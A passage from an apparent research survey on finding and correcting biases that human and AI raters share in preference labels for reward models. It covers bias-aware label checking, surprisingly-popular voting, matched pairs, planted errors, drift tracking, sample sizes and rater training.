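These gains show that patterns of dependence between judges can contain useful information. But the "right" answer on toxicity was whatever at least half of a group of human annotators had chosen, so a bias that people and AI judges share would count as accuracy. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of automated ratings, and treats the human labels as the gold standard. It can correct AI judges where they differ from people, but it can't correct errors in the human labels themselves.

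### How JABER handles a suspected shared bias

JABER is designed to help a company decide whether to trust a label it already has. The company can accept the label, ask another reviewer whether it is right, get a new label, send the item to a final arbiter or leave it unresolved. JABER chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, including the price of further checks and the harm from a wrong label.

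The company must first give JABER the features that might bias reviewers, such as length, and the label each feature favors. It must also supply the initial probability that the label is right, the probability that each bias is active, the strength of each bias, and the reliability and cost of each kind of check. JABER assumes that a bias stays either active or inactive throughout the checks on one item.

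JABER calculates the probability that a reviewer supports the label as

1 / (1 + e^−(w + d)) if the label is right

1 / (1 + e^−(−w + d)) if the label is wrong

where w is the reviewer's reliability and d is how strongly an active bias pushes the reviewer towards the label. With w = 1 and no bias, reviewers support a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If a bias with d = 2 favors a wrong label, they support it 73% of the time, exactly as they would support a right label without the bias.

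Suppose seven of ten reviewers support the label and three oppose it. If we start with a 50% chance that the label is right and ignore the bias, we calculate a 98% chance after the reviews. Yang and colleagues prove that when d is larger than w, the probability calculated this way for a wrong label keeps rising as reviews accumulate.

JABER avoids this false certainty by keeping both explanations open. If the label starts with a 60% chance of being right and d = 2 as before, its final probability after any large number of reviews depends on what the company assumed about the bias:

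| Assumed probability that the bias is active | Final probability that the label is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |

Thousands of reviews cannot show which row is correct. That requires a different kind of check, one that the bias affects less relative to the check's reliability. A new label from someone who hasn't seen the first one might help, but not if the same wording misleads everyone equally.

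Yang and colleagues tested JABER on 40 factual claims, with AI models as the reviewers. Eight claims started with a wrong label. The researchers gave the same background account, which was sometimes false, to the models that reviewed or replaced labels. The arbiter did not see this account and searched for evidence independently.

One claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*. The initial label was right, but the account gave a date one day too late, which misled both the reviewer and the model that supplied a new label. JABER gave the new, wrong label a 76% probability of being right. This was too low to accept the label, so JABER sent the claim to the arbiter, which restored the correct one.

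JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, and a version that ignored shared bias made only one. A simpler version that tracked bias and correctness separately also made no errors and cost only 2.7% more than JABER. When the researchers lowered the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19% more than that simpler version. On a set of health questions, JABER underestimated the reliability of new labels and left every question unresolved, although 80% of the new labels would have been right.

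To use JABER with preference raters, a company would need to estimate which features bias them, how often and how strongly. Yang and colleagues estimated their settings from 16 claims with known answers. A company without claims like these would have to guess, and the table above shows how much the guess can matter.

### Asking raters to predict other raters' answers

The "surprisingly popular" method does not require knowing the right answers, but it asks each person to answer the question and predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect most people to get it wrong.

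The method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives an example in which 60% of people say yes and expect 90% of others to agree, while 40% say no and expect 60% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. Only 60% say yes, so the method chooses no, which is correct.

This works because the predictions contain information that the votes lack. People who know something that most others don't can see both why they are right and why others will be wrong. Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the answer best supported by the available evidence if people reason correctly and share an understanding of how votes would split under each possible answer. The method can still choose a wrong answer if the evidence is misleading.

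Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and smaller for general knowledge, at 14%. Most average predictions in the general knowledge study were close to an even split, so the method had few chances to overturn a majority.

The professionals in the art study shared an error similar to those that worry AI developers. They knew that most works sell for under $30,000, so they tended to guess low when unsure. For a work worth $100,000, an individual professional had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method partly corrected this by accepting the higher price range when only about a quarter of the panel chose it.

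*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* later found that the method did better than media experts and a statistical formula based on the teams' past results. The researchers describe these results as exploratory and in need of replication.

For preference labels, the method's success would depend on whether careful raters realize that others will be fooled. Suppose 70% of raters choose a confident but wrong response and expect 80% of others to do the same. If the 30% who notice the error expect 70% of others to miss it, the average prediction is 77%. The response's actual support of 70% is lower than that, so the method rejects it. But if the careful raters think the error is obvious and expect only 20% of others to miss it, the average prediction falls to 62%, and the method selects the wrong response.

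Experience could make raters' predictions of each other's votes less useful. Raters who regularly learn how others voted may come to predict that 70% will choose the confident response, whichever response they prefer. The vote would then match the prediction, and neither response would be surprisingly popular. Excluding raters whose agreement with others falls below a cut-off would do more damage, because it could remove the careful raters whose votes and predictions the method needs.

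## Tests that reveal a shared error and track it over time

A company needs evidence from outside the labels to find an error that most raters share. Statistical models of raters cannot supply that evidence by themselves. The company can give raters items on which biased and sound judgment lead to different answers, have experts check a sample of labels, or look for the bias in a reward model trained on the labels. Tracking a bias over months is harder because the raters, the guidelines and the AI model may all change.

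### Items with answers that do not depend on raters

The most direct test uses comparisons in which a calculation, a program or an original source settles which response is better. The suspected feature should favor the right answer in half of the items and the wrong answer in the other half. To test for a bias towards length, for example, a company could prepare 200 pairs of answers to factual questions, with the longer answer correct in 100 of them:

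| Rater | Correct when the longer answer is right | Correct when the shorter answer is right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Favors length | 92% | 68% | 80% |

The two raters have the same overall accuracy, so only the gap between the middle columns reveals the bias. If most raters show a similar gap, the pool shares the bias. An unbalanced set could hide the bias. For example, if the longer answer were right in 70% of pairs, the rater who favors length would score about 85% overall and look better than the unbiased one.

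The test can mislead if staff write the answers from their own judgment, because they may share the raters' bias. It also covers only questions with checkable answers. Raters who don't favor longer responses when checking a sum might still favor them when comparing career advice.

### Pairs that differ in only one feature

Matched pairs allow the same test on questions without a right answer. The company produces a second version of a response, changing only its length, confidence or agreement with the user. It then shows raters both versions in random order. If the extra length adds nothing, raters have no good reason to choose the longer version more than half the time.

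Testing whether raters favor confidence takes more care, because a confident tone suits a well-established fact. A company could write a cautious and a confident version of each of several claims, some true and some false. Raters who prefer the confident version of a false claim are making an error. To test whether raters favor agreement, the company could keep both responses the same and change only the opinion that the user expresses in the prompt. If raters' choices follow the user's opinion on a factual question, the raters are rewarding agreement.

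Changing only one feature of a response is difficult. Companies would probably use an AI model to rewrite responses, but the model may also correct typing errors or alter the tone. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by having the model rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. The test compares the two rewrites, which should both contain the model's incidental changes. Adding the second rewrite significantly changed the estimated effects of several features, including length, on reward models' scores.

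Changing a sentence's wording usually changes its length too. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, controlled for length when they tested whether reward models give higher scores to sentences with "rather than" clauses. They scored 424 sentences from research papers in three versions: as written, with the clause deleted, and with the clause replaced by an ordinary one of the same length. All four reward models gave the originals a higher average score than the shortened sentences. But adding the ordinary clause produced 54% to 70% of that gain, so comparing only the first two versions would have greatly overstated the effect of "rather than".

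Raters may also behave differently when they can tell what the test is about. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found little human preference for padding, told participants to pay close attention to content and formatting. That instruction may have made them more critical than raters in ordinary work. A company can reduce this problem by scattering matched pairs among normal comparisons and giving no special instructions.

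### Planted errors

A company can also insert known errors into otherwise correct material and count how many raters catch. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with 12 experts from universities in Taiwan who had teaching experience. The experts scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and explanations from an AI system, also called EduPanel, and rated how much they agreed with each score.

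The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They warned the experts that the system could make mistakes, but did not say that they had planted any. After screening, 26 planted errors remained, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. The researchers counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the wrong score as 1 or 2 out of 5.

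| Score shown to the experts | Share of ratings that rejected it |
|---|---|
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Planted error, too generous | 51% |
| Planted error, too harsh | 40% |
| Planted error, two points off | 29% |
| Planted error, three points off | 41% |
| Planted error, four points off | 55% |
| Correct score | 10% |

The experts caught 44% of the errors, and missed nearly half of those that were four points off on a five-point scale. They also rejected 10% of the correct scores. These rates give an estimated sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means the experts could partly tell correct scores from incorrect ones but were biased toward accepting scores.

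The experts' own scores would have revealed much less, because the experts revised them in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct score. A company that plants errors should therefore record which response raters choose and also ask them directly whether something is wrong.

A company could test preference raters for a shared bias by putting the same false claim into a cautious response and a confident one, then showing each version to different raters. If 60% of raters catch the claim in the cautious version and 35% catch it in the confident one, the wording has affected their judgment. Adding accurate responses in both styles would show whether confident wording makes raters worse at telling false claims from true ones or only less willing to flag anything.

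Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of their 34 planted errors because the experts' consensus was unclear or spotting the error required knowledge outside the video. That made the remaining errors fair to use but removed the kind of mistake that people without specialist knowledge are most likely to share. Planting many errors could also change raters' standards, since people judge a category differently when it becomes more common.

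### Slow review by experts

Expert review can find errors that nobody thought to plant. The company draws a random sample of finished comparisons and gives experts enough time to check each claim against sources. If it reviews 400 labels and finds 10% of them wrong, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. If 30 of the 40 wrong labels favor the more confident response, raters are probably biased towards confident responses.

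The sample sent to experts must include comparisons on which all the raters agreed, because a strong shared bias leads raters to agree. A company that sends experts only the disputed items could miss that bias.

The experts may also share the bias. One biology video in Dong and colleagues' study wrongly said that a cell copies its DNA during the first stage of meiosis; the copying happens before meiosis begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they worked alone. One remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

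Suppose raters choose the worse response in 60 of 100 pairs where it sounds more confident, and the experts make the same mistake in 30 of those 60. If the experts make no other mistakes, their review will show only 30 of the raters' 60 errors. The company can check how far to trust the experts by giving them planted errors and matched pairs too. Requiring the experts to look up each claim should help more than relying on their seniority, because a source can contradict an impression that everyone shares.

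Reviewers should also decide before they see anyone else's answer. In the EduPanel study, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. Measured against those scores, seeing the AI's comments reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points, from 0.87 to 0.73. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores based only on the experts' independent ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

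### Checking whether raters follow the rule they were given

The pattern of labels sometimes shows that raters are not applying the stated rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied judgments of whether a summary is faithful to its source. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But most datasets give each summary only one overall label, and the researchers suspected that raters accept a summary if most of it is right.

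They asked five AI models to score each sentence separately, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, then took the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence scores. The minimum is 1 only if every sentence is supported, which matches the strict rule. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences out of three gets 0.67. They then measured which correlated better with the human labels.

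If people follow the strict rule and the sentence judgments are perfect, the minimum is identical to the human label and the mean is not. As an illustration, suppose every summary has three sentences and each sentence has an 80% chance of being supported:

| Rule that people follow | Correlation of their labels with the minimum | Correlation of their labels with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only if all three sentences are supported | 1.00 | 0.89 |
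| Accept if at least two are supported | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The AI models sometimes misjudge sentences, and these mistakes hurt the minimum more than the mean because a single false alarm turns the minimum from 1 to 0. The mean could therefore do better even if people had followed the strict rule. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes that would take. If people followed the rule, the minimum should do better as long as the models misjudge fewer than 17.5% of sentences on one dataset, 32.2% on another, and 50% on the remaining two. The researchers checked 100 summaries by hand and found that all five models were below the limit on every dataset. So if the mean still correlates with the labels at least as well as the minimum does, people cannot have been applying the strict rule.

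The table gives the correlations for the most accurate of the five models, and the number of models for which the mean did better:

| Dataset | Summaries | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

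Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries labeled "faithful" that contained at least one sentence that all five models rejected. They rechecked 78 such sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported, so some of the accepted summaries contained errors.

The evidence is weaker than the numbers of models suggest. On AggreFact-Other, the researchers discarded 54% of the sentences they checked as unclear or incomplete, which left 28 for estimating the models' error rate. HaluEval uses reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, so some of its "faithful" labels may record where a summary came from rather than anyone's judgment of it. The proof also assumes that a model's mistakes on different sentences are independent. But a further analysis of two datasets with human labels for individual sentences found the same pattern among the claims within a sentence.

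Raters can be biased even when the gap between the correlations is small. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher even when 60% of the labels came from raters who accepted a summary if at least half its sentences were supported.

A company could use the same idea for preference raters who must reject any response that contains a false claim. It would ask them for a separate verdict on each claim in a sample of responses, then check whether their overall choices follow from those verdicts. The test needs a clear rule, so it would not work if the guidelines only asked for the better response overall.

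### Looking for the bias in a reward model

Since a reward model learns from raters' labels, its scores may reveal what they favor. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how strongly a reward model rewards each of a list of features. They used a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses and asked GPT-4 Turbo to record whether each response had features such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted the equation

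reward = baseline for the prompt + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

where each x is 1 if the response has a certain feature and 0 if it does not. The coefficient β is the number of points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. Revel and colleagues call it the feature imprint.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in a reward model trained only on other data to 2.09 in one also trained on this dataset, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Much of the second model's preference for eloquence probably came from outside this dataset, since the first model's preference was already stronger. Someone who examined only the second model could mistakenly blame the dataset's raters for it.

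After training, the reward model still scored the response that raters had rejected higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it, but in only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed. Some of the labels that both models disagreed with may be wrong, so they are good candidates for expert review. But the AI models could also share a bias that the raters don't have.

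The imprint is a correlation, so it can point to the wrong feature. If eloquent responses also tend to be more accurate and accuracy is not on the list, some of the effect of accuracy will look like an effect of eloquence. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery and confidence as the features most likely to be linked with length, so a company that suspects one of the three should measure them all. Rewriting responses gives stronger evidence because it changes the feature directly. When Revel and colleagues rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to disagree with the human labels.

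A list of features can also omit the one that matters. *What's In My Human Feedback?* presents a method that finds features in the data without a list, using sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that break a complex representation into simpler parts. The method also distinguishes the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally confident, the labels cannot show whether raters prefer confidence.

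Even a real bias in a reward model may not come from raters. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on identical preference data had different biases when they started from different language models. Reward models can also exaggerate raters' preferences, as they did with padding in the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

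To narrow down the cause, a company could train several reward models from the same language model, each on labels from a different month. Apart from chance variation in training, any change in how much length affects their scores would then come from the labels or the responses being labeled. Training two different language models on the same labels would show how much of the bias came from the language model. The company would still need to test the raters directly to confirm that they have the bias.

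### Why a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret

Suppose that raters chose the longer response in 60% of pairs in January and 55% in July. The company might conclude that they had learned to see through padding, but there are at least three other explanations:

| Cause | How it could produce the fall | Comparison that would help to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Raters stop treating length as a sign of quality | The same raters judge the same pairs in January and July |
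| Dropout | Raters who favor length leave | Compare the January labels of those who stayed and those who left |
| New guidelines | The instructions now ask for concise answers | New raters judge the same pairs, half under the old guidelines and half under the new |
| New model | The responses differ less in length, or padding has become more obvious | Raters judge some of January's pairs among July's |

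Any of these could explain the whole change. For example, raters might choose the longer response 70% of the time when it is much longer and 50% of the time when the lengths are similar. If the share of pairs with a large difference in length drops from half to a quarter, the overall rate falls from 60% to 55%, even though no rater's behavior has changed.

The causes can also cancel each other out. If raters become more biased but the new model's responses are more similar in length, the overall rate might not change, so a steady rate doesn't prove that raters have stayed the same.

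### Repeating old items without telling raters

Hidden repeats keep the items constant. The company mixes some of the comparisons that raters judged earlier with new ones, without showing raters their previous answers. Many labels will change even if no rater's judgment has drifted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases.

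The direction of the changes distinguishes drift from ordinary inconsistency. Suppose a company repeats 200 comparisons, and 40 choices switch to the longer response while 20 switch away from it. The share of choices favoring the longer response has risen by ten percentage points. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

Only counting how many labels changed can miss such patterns. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person labeled the stages of a conflict in the same texts several times, months apart. The sequences of labels had shifted out of step with one another, rather than differing mainly in a few difficult passages.

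Zamaraeva and colleagues included hidden repeats when two of them labeled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Neither annotator's changes are evidence of drift.

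However, the second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. Each repeat came from the same batch as the original, so the repeats could not reveal a change between batches. The batches contained different sentences, so the material may explain part of the rise. To detect slow drift, a company should repeat items from the first week in weeks 2, 10 and 30.

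The researchers also shuffled old and new papers together, so any drift should affect both groups about equally. This should keep drift from biasing the comparison between the groups, but drift could still bias the overall rate of annoyance.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or the dates needed for this kind of check. A company should save both, along with response times and the order in which each rater saw the items, as in the image labels that Mou and colleagues analyzed.

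Repeats alone cannot reveal a constant bias, so a company should use matched pairs or checked items for some of the repeats. These would show the size of the bias and any change in it.

### Comparing new and experienced raters

A company that did not plan ahead can give the same items to new and experienced raters in the same week, so that both groups work under the same guidelines and judge the same model's responses. The new raters should receive the items before they have done much other work.

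The difference between new and experienced raters reflects both learning and dropout, and the company can't separate the two without records from the experienced raters' first week. The company may also have changed how it recruits, so new raters don't always resemble what the experienced raters were like when they started.

Raters' errors can change within months, so a single comparison is not enough. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews research on exam raters, including a study that adjusted scores on a clinical skills test for each rater's severity. The adjustments worked for the first month or two, but after five or six months the old severity estimates no longer helped and could make the scores worse. Another study found that some raters who had seemed stable over days or weeks drifted significantly over three months.

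Companies should also track how well raters tell good essays from bad ones, not just how strict they are. In Park's simulations, changes in this ability had a larger effect on how accurately a statistical model could sort essays into the right categories, while changes in strictness had little effect. A test that includes both sound and faulty responses can measure the two separately.

### Assigning feedback at random

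None of these comparisons shows whether feedback caused an improvement. In the EduPanel study, for example, the experts' scores became more accurate after they saw the AI's comments, but they were also rating the videos for a second time. Dong and colleagues had no group that rated twice without the AI, so they could not separate the effect of the comments from the effect of practice.

Randomly assigning raters to receive accurate feedback or none isolates the effect of feedback, as long as both groups otherwise do the same work. All raters should take a test of matched pairs and items with known answers before the feedback starts, and a second one, without feedback, several weeks later. The second test should cover new topics and have a different mix of good and bad responses.

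Suppose raters who receive feedback and raters who don't both begin by choosing the padded response in 60% of pairs. The group with feedback ends at 50% and the other at 56%. New guidelines or general practice could explain the four-point fall that both groups share, so the estimated effect of feedback is the remaining six points. A third group could receive consensus feedback, based on the majority's answers, to test whether it makes a shared bias worse.

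The company should randomize raters rather than items, because a rater who learns from feedback on one item will apply the lesson to the next. It also has to keep the feedback from reaching the other group. Hoskens and Wilson believed that such leakage had spoiled their comparison.

Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment if feedback drives weak raters away. The company should therefore try to test everyone who started, perhaps by paying former raters to take the final test.

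### How many comparisons a test needs

Small changes in a bias require large samples. The starting rate of 60% in the examples is plausible for ordinary data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which an AI annotator with an instruction to prefer longer responses matched about 57% of human labels in two public datasets. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of comparisons needed in each period is

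n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test will show a change 5% of the time when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. To detect a fall from 60% to 55%, n must be about 1,530 comparisons in each period. For a fall from 60% to 58%, it must be about 9,500.

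This formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. They are not if each rater supplies many of them, because some people consistently like length more than others do. With m comparisons per rater and a correlation of ρ between one rater's choices, the total has to be larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.05 and different raters take part in each period, the fall from 60% to 55% requires:

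| Comparisons per rater | Comparisons needed per period | Raters needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 10 | 2,220 | 222 |
| 50 | 5,280 | 106 |
| 200 | 16,760 | 84 |

Asking each rater for more comparisons soon stops helping. Even with unlimited comparisons from each rater, the company would need at least 77 raters per period. A company with only 30 can do better by testing the same raters on the same pairs in both periods, because each rater's lasting taste for length then cancels out. The pairs also need to be numerous and varied, since thousands of judgments of the same 20 pairs would mostly show how raters respond to those 20.

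## Training raters and running preference data collection over months or years

A team that finds a shared bias can try to change its raters, the rating task, the way the reward model learns from labels, or the data it pays for. Retraining raters improves only future labels. Changing how the reward model learns can also help with existing labels, if the team can tell which ones to distrust.

### Teaching raters to follow a rule

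Training a reward model requires assuming a preference model, a formula for how people choose between two options. If raters choose differently, the reward model may learn the wrong scores. One remedy is to find a formula that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose as the assumed formula predicts.

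Participants learned a simple computer game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short drives. The partial return rule favors the drive that has earned more points so far. The regret rule favors the drive whose moves come closer to the best possible ones. If one van heads for the destination while another turns away to pick up a coin, the regret rule favors the first and the partial return rule favors the second.

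The researchers steered people towards each rule in three ways. They displayed the points or the regret for each drive, trained people to work out that number and choose by it, or only reworded the question. The training included 12 practice pairs with feedback. In a follow-up, people trained on the van game and then judged a spaceship game with different scoring. The table shows how many choices followed each rule, first in a control group and then in the group steered towards the rule:

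| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the numbers worked for both rules, but a company can do this only if it already knows the right scores. Training also worked for both when people stayed with the same game. In the new game, people trained in partial return followed it far more often than the control group did, but training in regret had no effect.

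Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people. Those who learned to do it found it harder to focus, but on average they rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also felt less able to do the calculation. The control group already followed the regret rule in 73% of choices, which left less room for improvement. For preference raters, a simple rule such as "open the cited source before choosing" may carry over to new topics better than one that requires a long calculation.

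Training may explain only part of the effect, because the trained groups also saw a question that named their rule, while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The results are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Apart from the test that displayed the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated each of their hundreds of choices as independent evidence.

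Rewording the question takes little effort, but its effects are hard to predict. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change them. In a version of the game that involved chance, neither of two reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one significantly moved choices towards a rule it was not meant to promote. A company should therefore test a new question on a small group before giving it to everyone.

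Raters can learn to follow a rule without judging correctly. People trained in partial return followed it in three-quarters of their choices, even though their average answer was only 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed with it. Rewards learned from their choices also produced worse play than rewards learned from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of the rule. A company could likewise train raters to prefer shorter answers very consistently without finding out whether shorter answers were better.

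### Lessons about bias and calibration meetings

Raters can also learn about biases directly. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, gave people either a 30-minute video or a computer game that took about an hour. Each explained three biases and how to counter them. The game also led players into making biased decisions, then gave them personal feedback and practice. The three biases included confirmation bias (the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favor of what one already believes) in one experiment and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first piece of information) in the other.

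| Reduction in bias score | Video, immediately | Video, at follow-up | Game, immediately | Game, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, follow-up after 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | 46% | 35% |
| Second experiment, follow-up after 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 32% | 24% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is stronger, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

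Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognizing biases and telling them apart, while those who had played the game showed less bias in their own answers. A quiz on the guidelines may therefore be a poor test of whether training has changed raters' judgments. Paying raters more for accuracy is not a safe substitute for training. Morewedge and colleagues note that stronger incentives can make bias worse when people don't know how to correct it.

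Training can also work when nothing reminds people of it. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) studied 290 graduate students who took a single training session on confirmation bias, some before and some after solving a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case measured bias. Those who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Who trained first depended on the course timetable, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

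These lessons covered general reasoning errors. A course for preference raters would have to cover errors such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident. Raters who learn to distrust confident answers might start to reject well-supported ones, so their practice should include confident answers that are well supported and confident answers that are not.

Calibration meetings, where raters discuss their disagreements, are closer to what a data vendor might do. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), seven graduate students in clinical psychology scored AI responses to people seeking mental health support. They scored 400 items, attended a workshop about their disagreements, then scored another 400. The reference scores were the consensus of the three experts who had written the scoring scheme.

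Six of the seven reviewers came to agree more with the experts, by up to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh reviewer's agreement fell by 0.9 points, and the researchers dropped that reviewer. Average agreement for all seven rose from 73.6% to 77.4%, and dropping the one reviewer raised it to 78.8%. The final panel's average was therefore 5.2 points higher than the original group's, but 1.4 of those points came from dropping the reviewer.

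The workshop may not have caused the remaining 3.8 points, because there was no control group and the second round used different items, which may have been easier. With about 400 items per round, chance could easily move one reviewer's score by up to six points, so only the two gains of 7.8 points are clearly larger than chance would explain. Even a real gain would show only that the reviewers had moved closer to the experts, who may have biases of their own.

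### Changing what raters do

A company can ask raters to score accuracy and style separately, but a rater's overall impression may still affect both scores, as the study by Hosking and colleagues suggests. It might help to have one person check accuracy while seeing only a plainly worded version of the response, and have someone else judge style. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference raters.

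Translation companies already separate finding errors from deciding how much they matter. Professional translators mark each error in a translation and its severity, and a fixed formula turns the marks into a score. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second look improves this work. Translators reviewed earlier marks without knowing whether the marks came from themselves, a colleague or an AI system, and they could delete, change or add marks.

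| Source of the original marks | Kept unchanged (Chinese–English / English–German) | New errors added per 100 original ones (Chinese–English / English–German) |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81% / 83% | 30 / 41 |
| Another translator | 62% / 67% | 59 / 55 |
| AI system | 48% / 48% | 174 / 202 |

Even when translators reviewed their own work, they marked many errors they had missed the first time. Review also raised agreement between translators who had worked separately. For English–German, two translators ranked a pair of translations the same way 57% of the time before review and 66% afterwards. For Chinese–English, the figure rose from 53% to 57%.

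Riley and colleagues conclude that review improved quality, but they measured agreement rather than accuracy because they had no established right answers. Many of the additional errors marked on review were probably real, since separate groups agreed more afterward. But if every translator overlooks mistranslations that read smoothly, they will overlook them again on review and still agree more about everything else.

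Reviewers can also accept false marks. The researchers added fake error marks to one document per language pair, and the average translator left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. One translator left 79% unchanged. A company could use review to find faults that raters missed, but the risk of accepting false marks is another reason for reviewers to record their own verdict first.

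### Giving suspect labels less weight

The Bradley–Terry model can include a number that describes how reliably raters choose the better response:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

Researchers call β the rationality parameter. If β is 0, raters choose at random. When response A scores one point higher than the other response, they choose it 62% of the time if β is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Developers usually use the same β for every label.

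A single β cannot correct a shared bias. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal responses 70% of the time. With β = 1, the best-fitting model scores the confident response 0.85 points higher. If the developer decides that raters are unreliable and sets β to 0.5, the confident response still scores higher, and the gap doubles to 1.69 points, because a less reliable rater would need a larger difference to choose the same way as often.

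Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore give each label its own β. An AI judge reads the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice. Then

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one-half, and k controls how sharply it falls. As an illustration, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully. A label with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and counts for almost nothing.

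The more common the bias is, the better the judge must separate biased labels from correct ones. If biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one, the right response gets the higher score only if each correct label has more than three times the β of each biased one. With the same θ and k, estimates of 0.6 for the biased labels and 0.4 for the correct ones give a β ratio of 2.7, which is too low. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 give a ratio of 7.4, which is high enough.

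Horter and colleagues took test questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases and, instead of using human raters, created preference labels that favored the biased answer a chosen share of the time. They then trained a small language model on these labels and measured how often it answered new questions correctly. The model had scored 42.4% before training.

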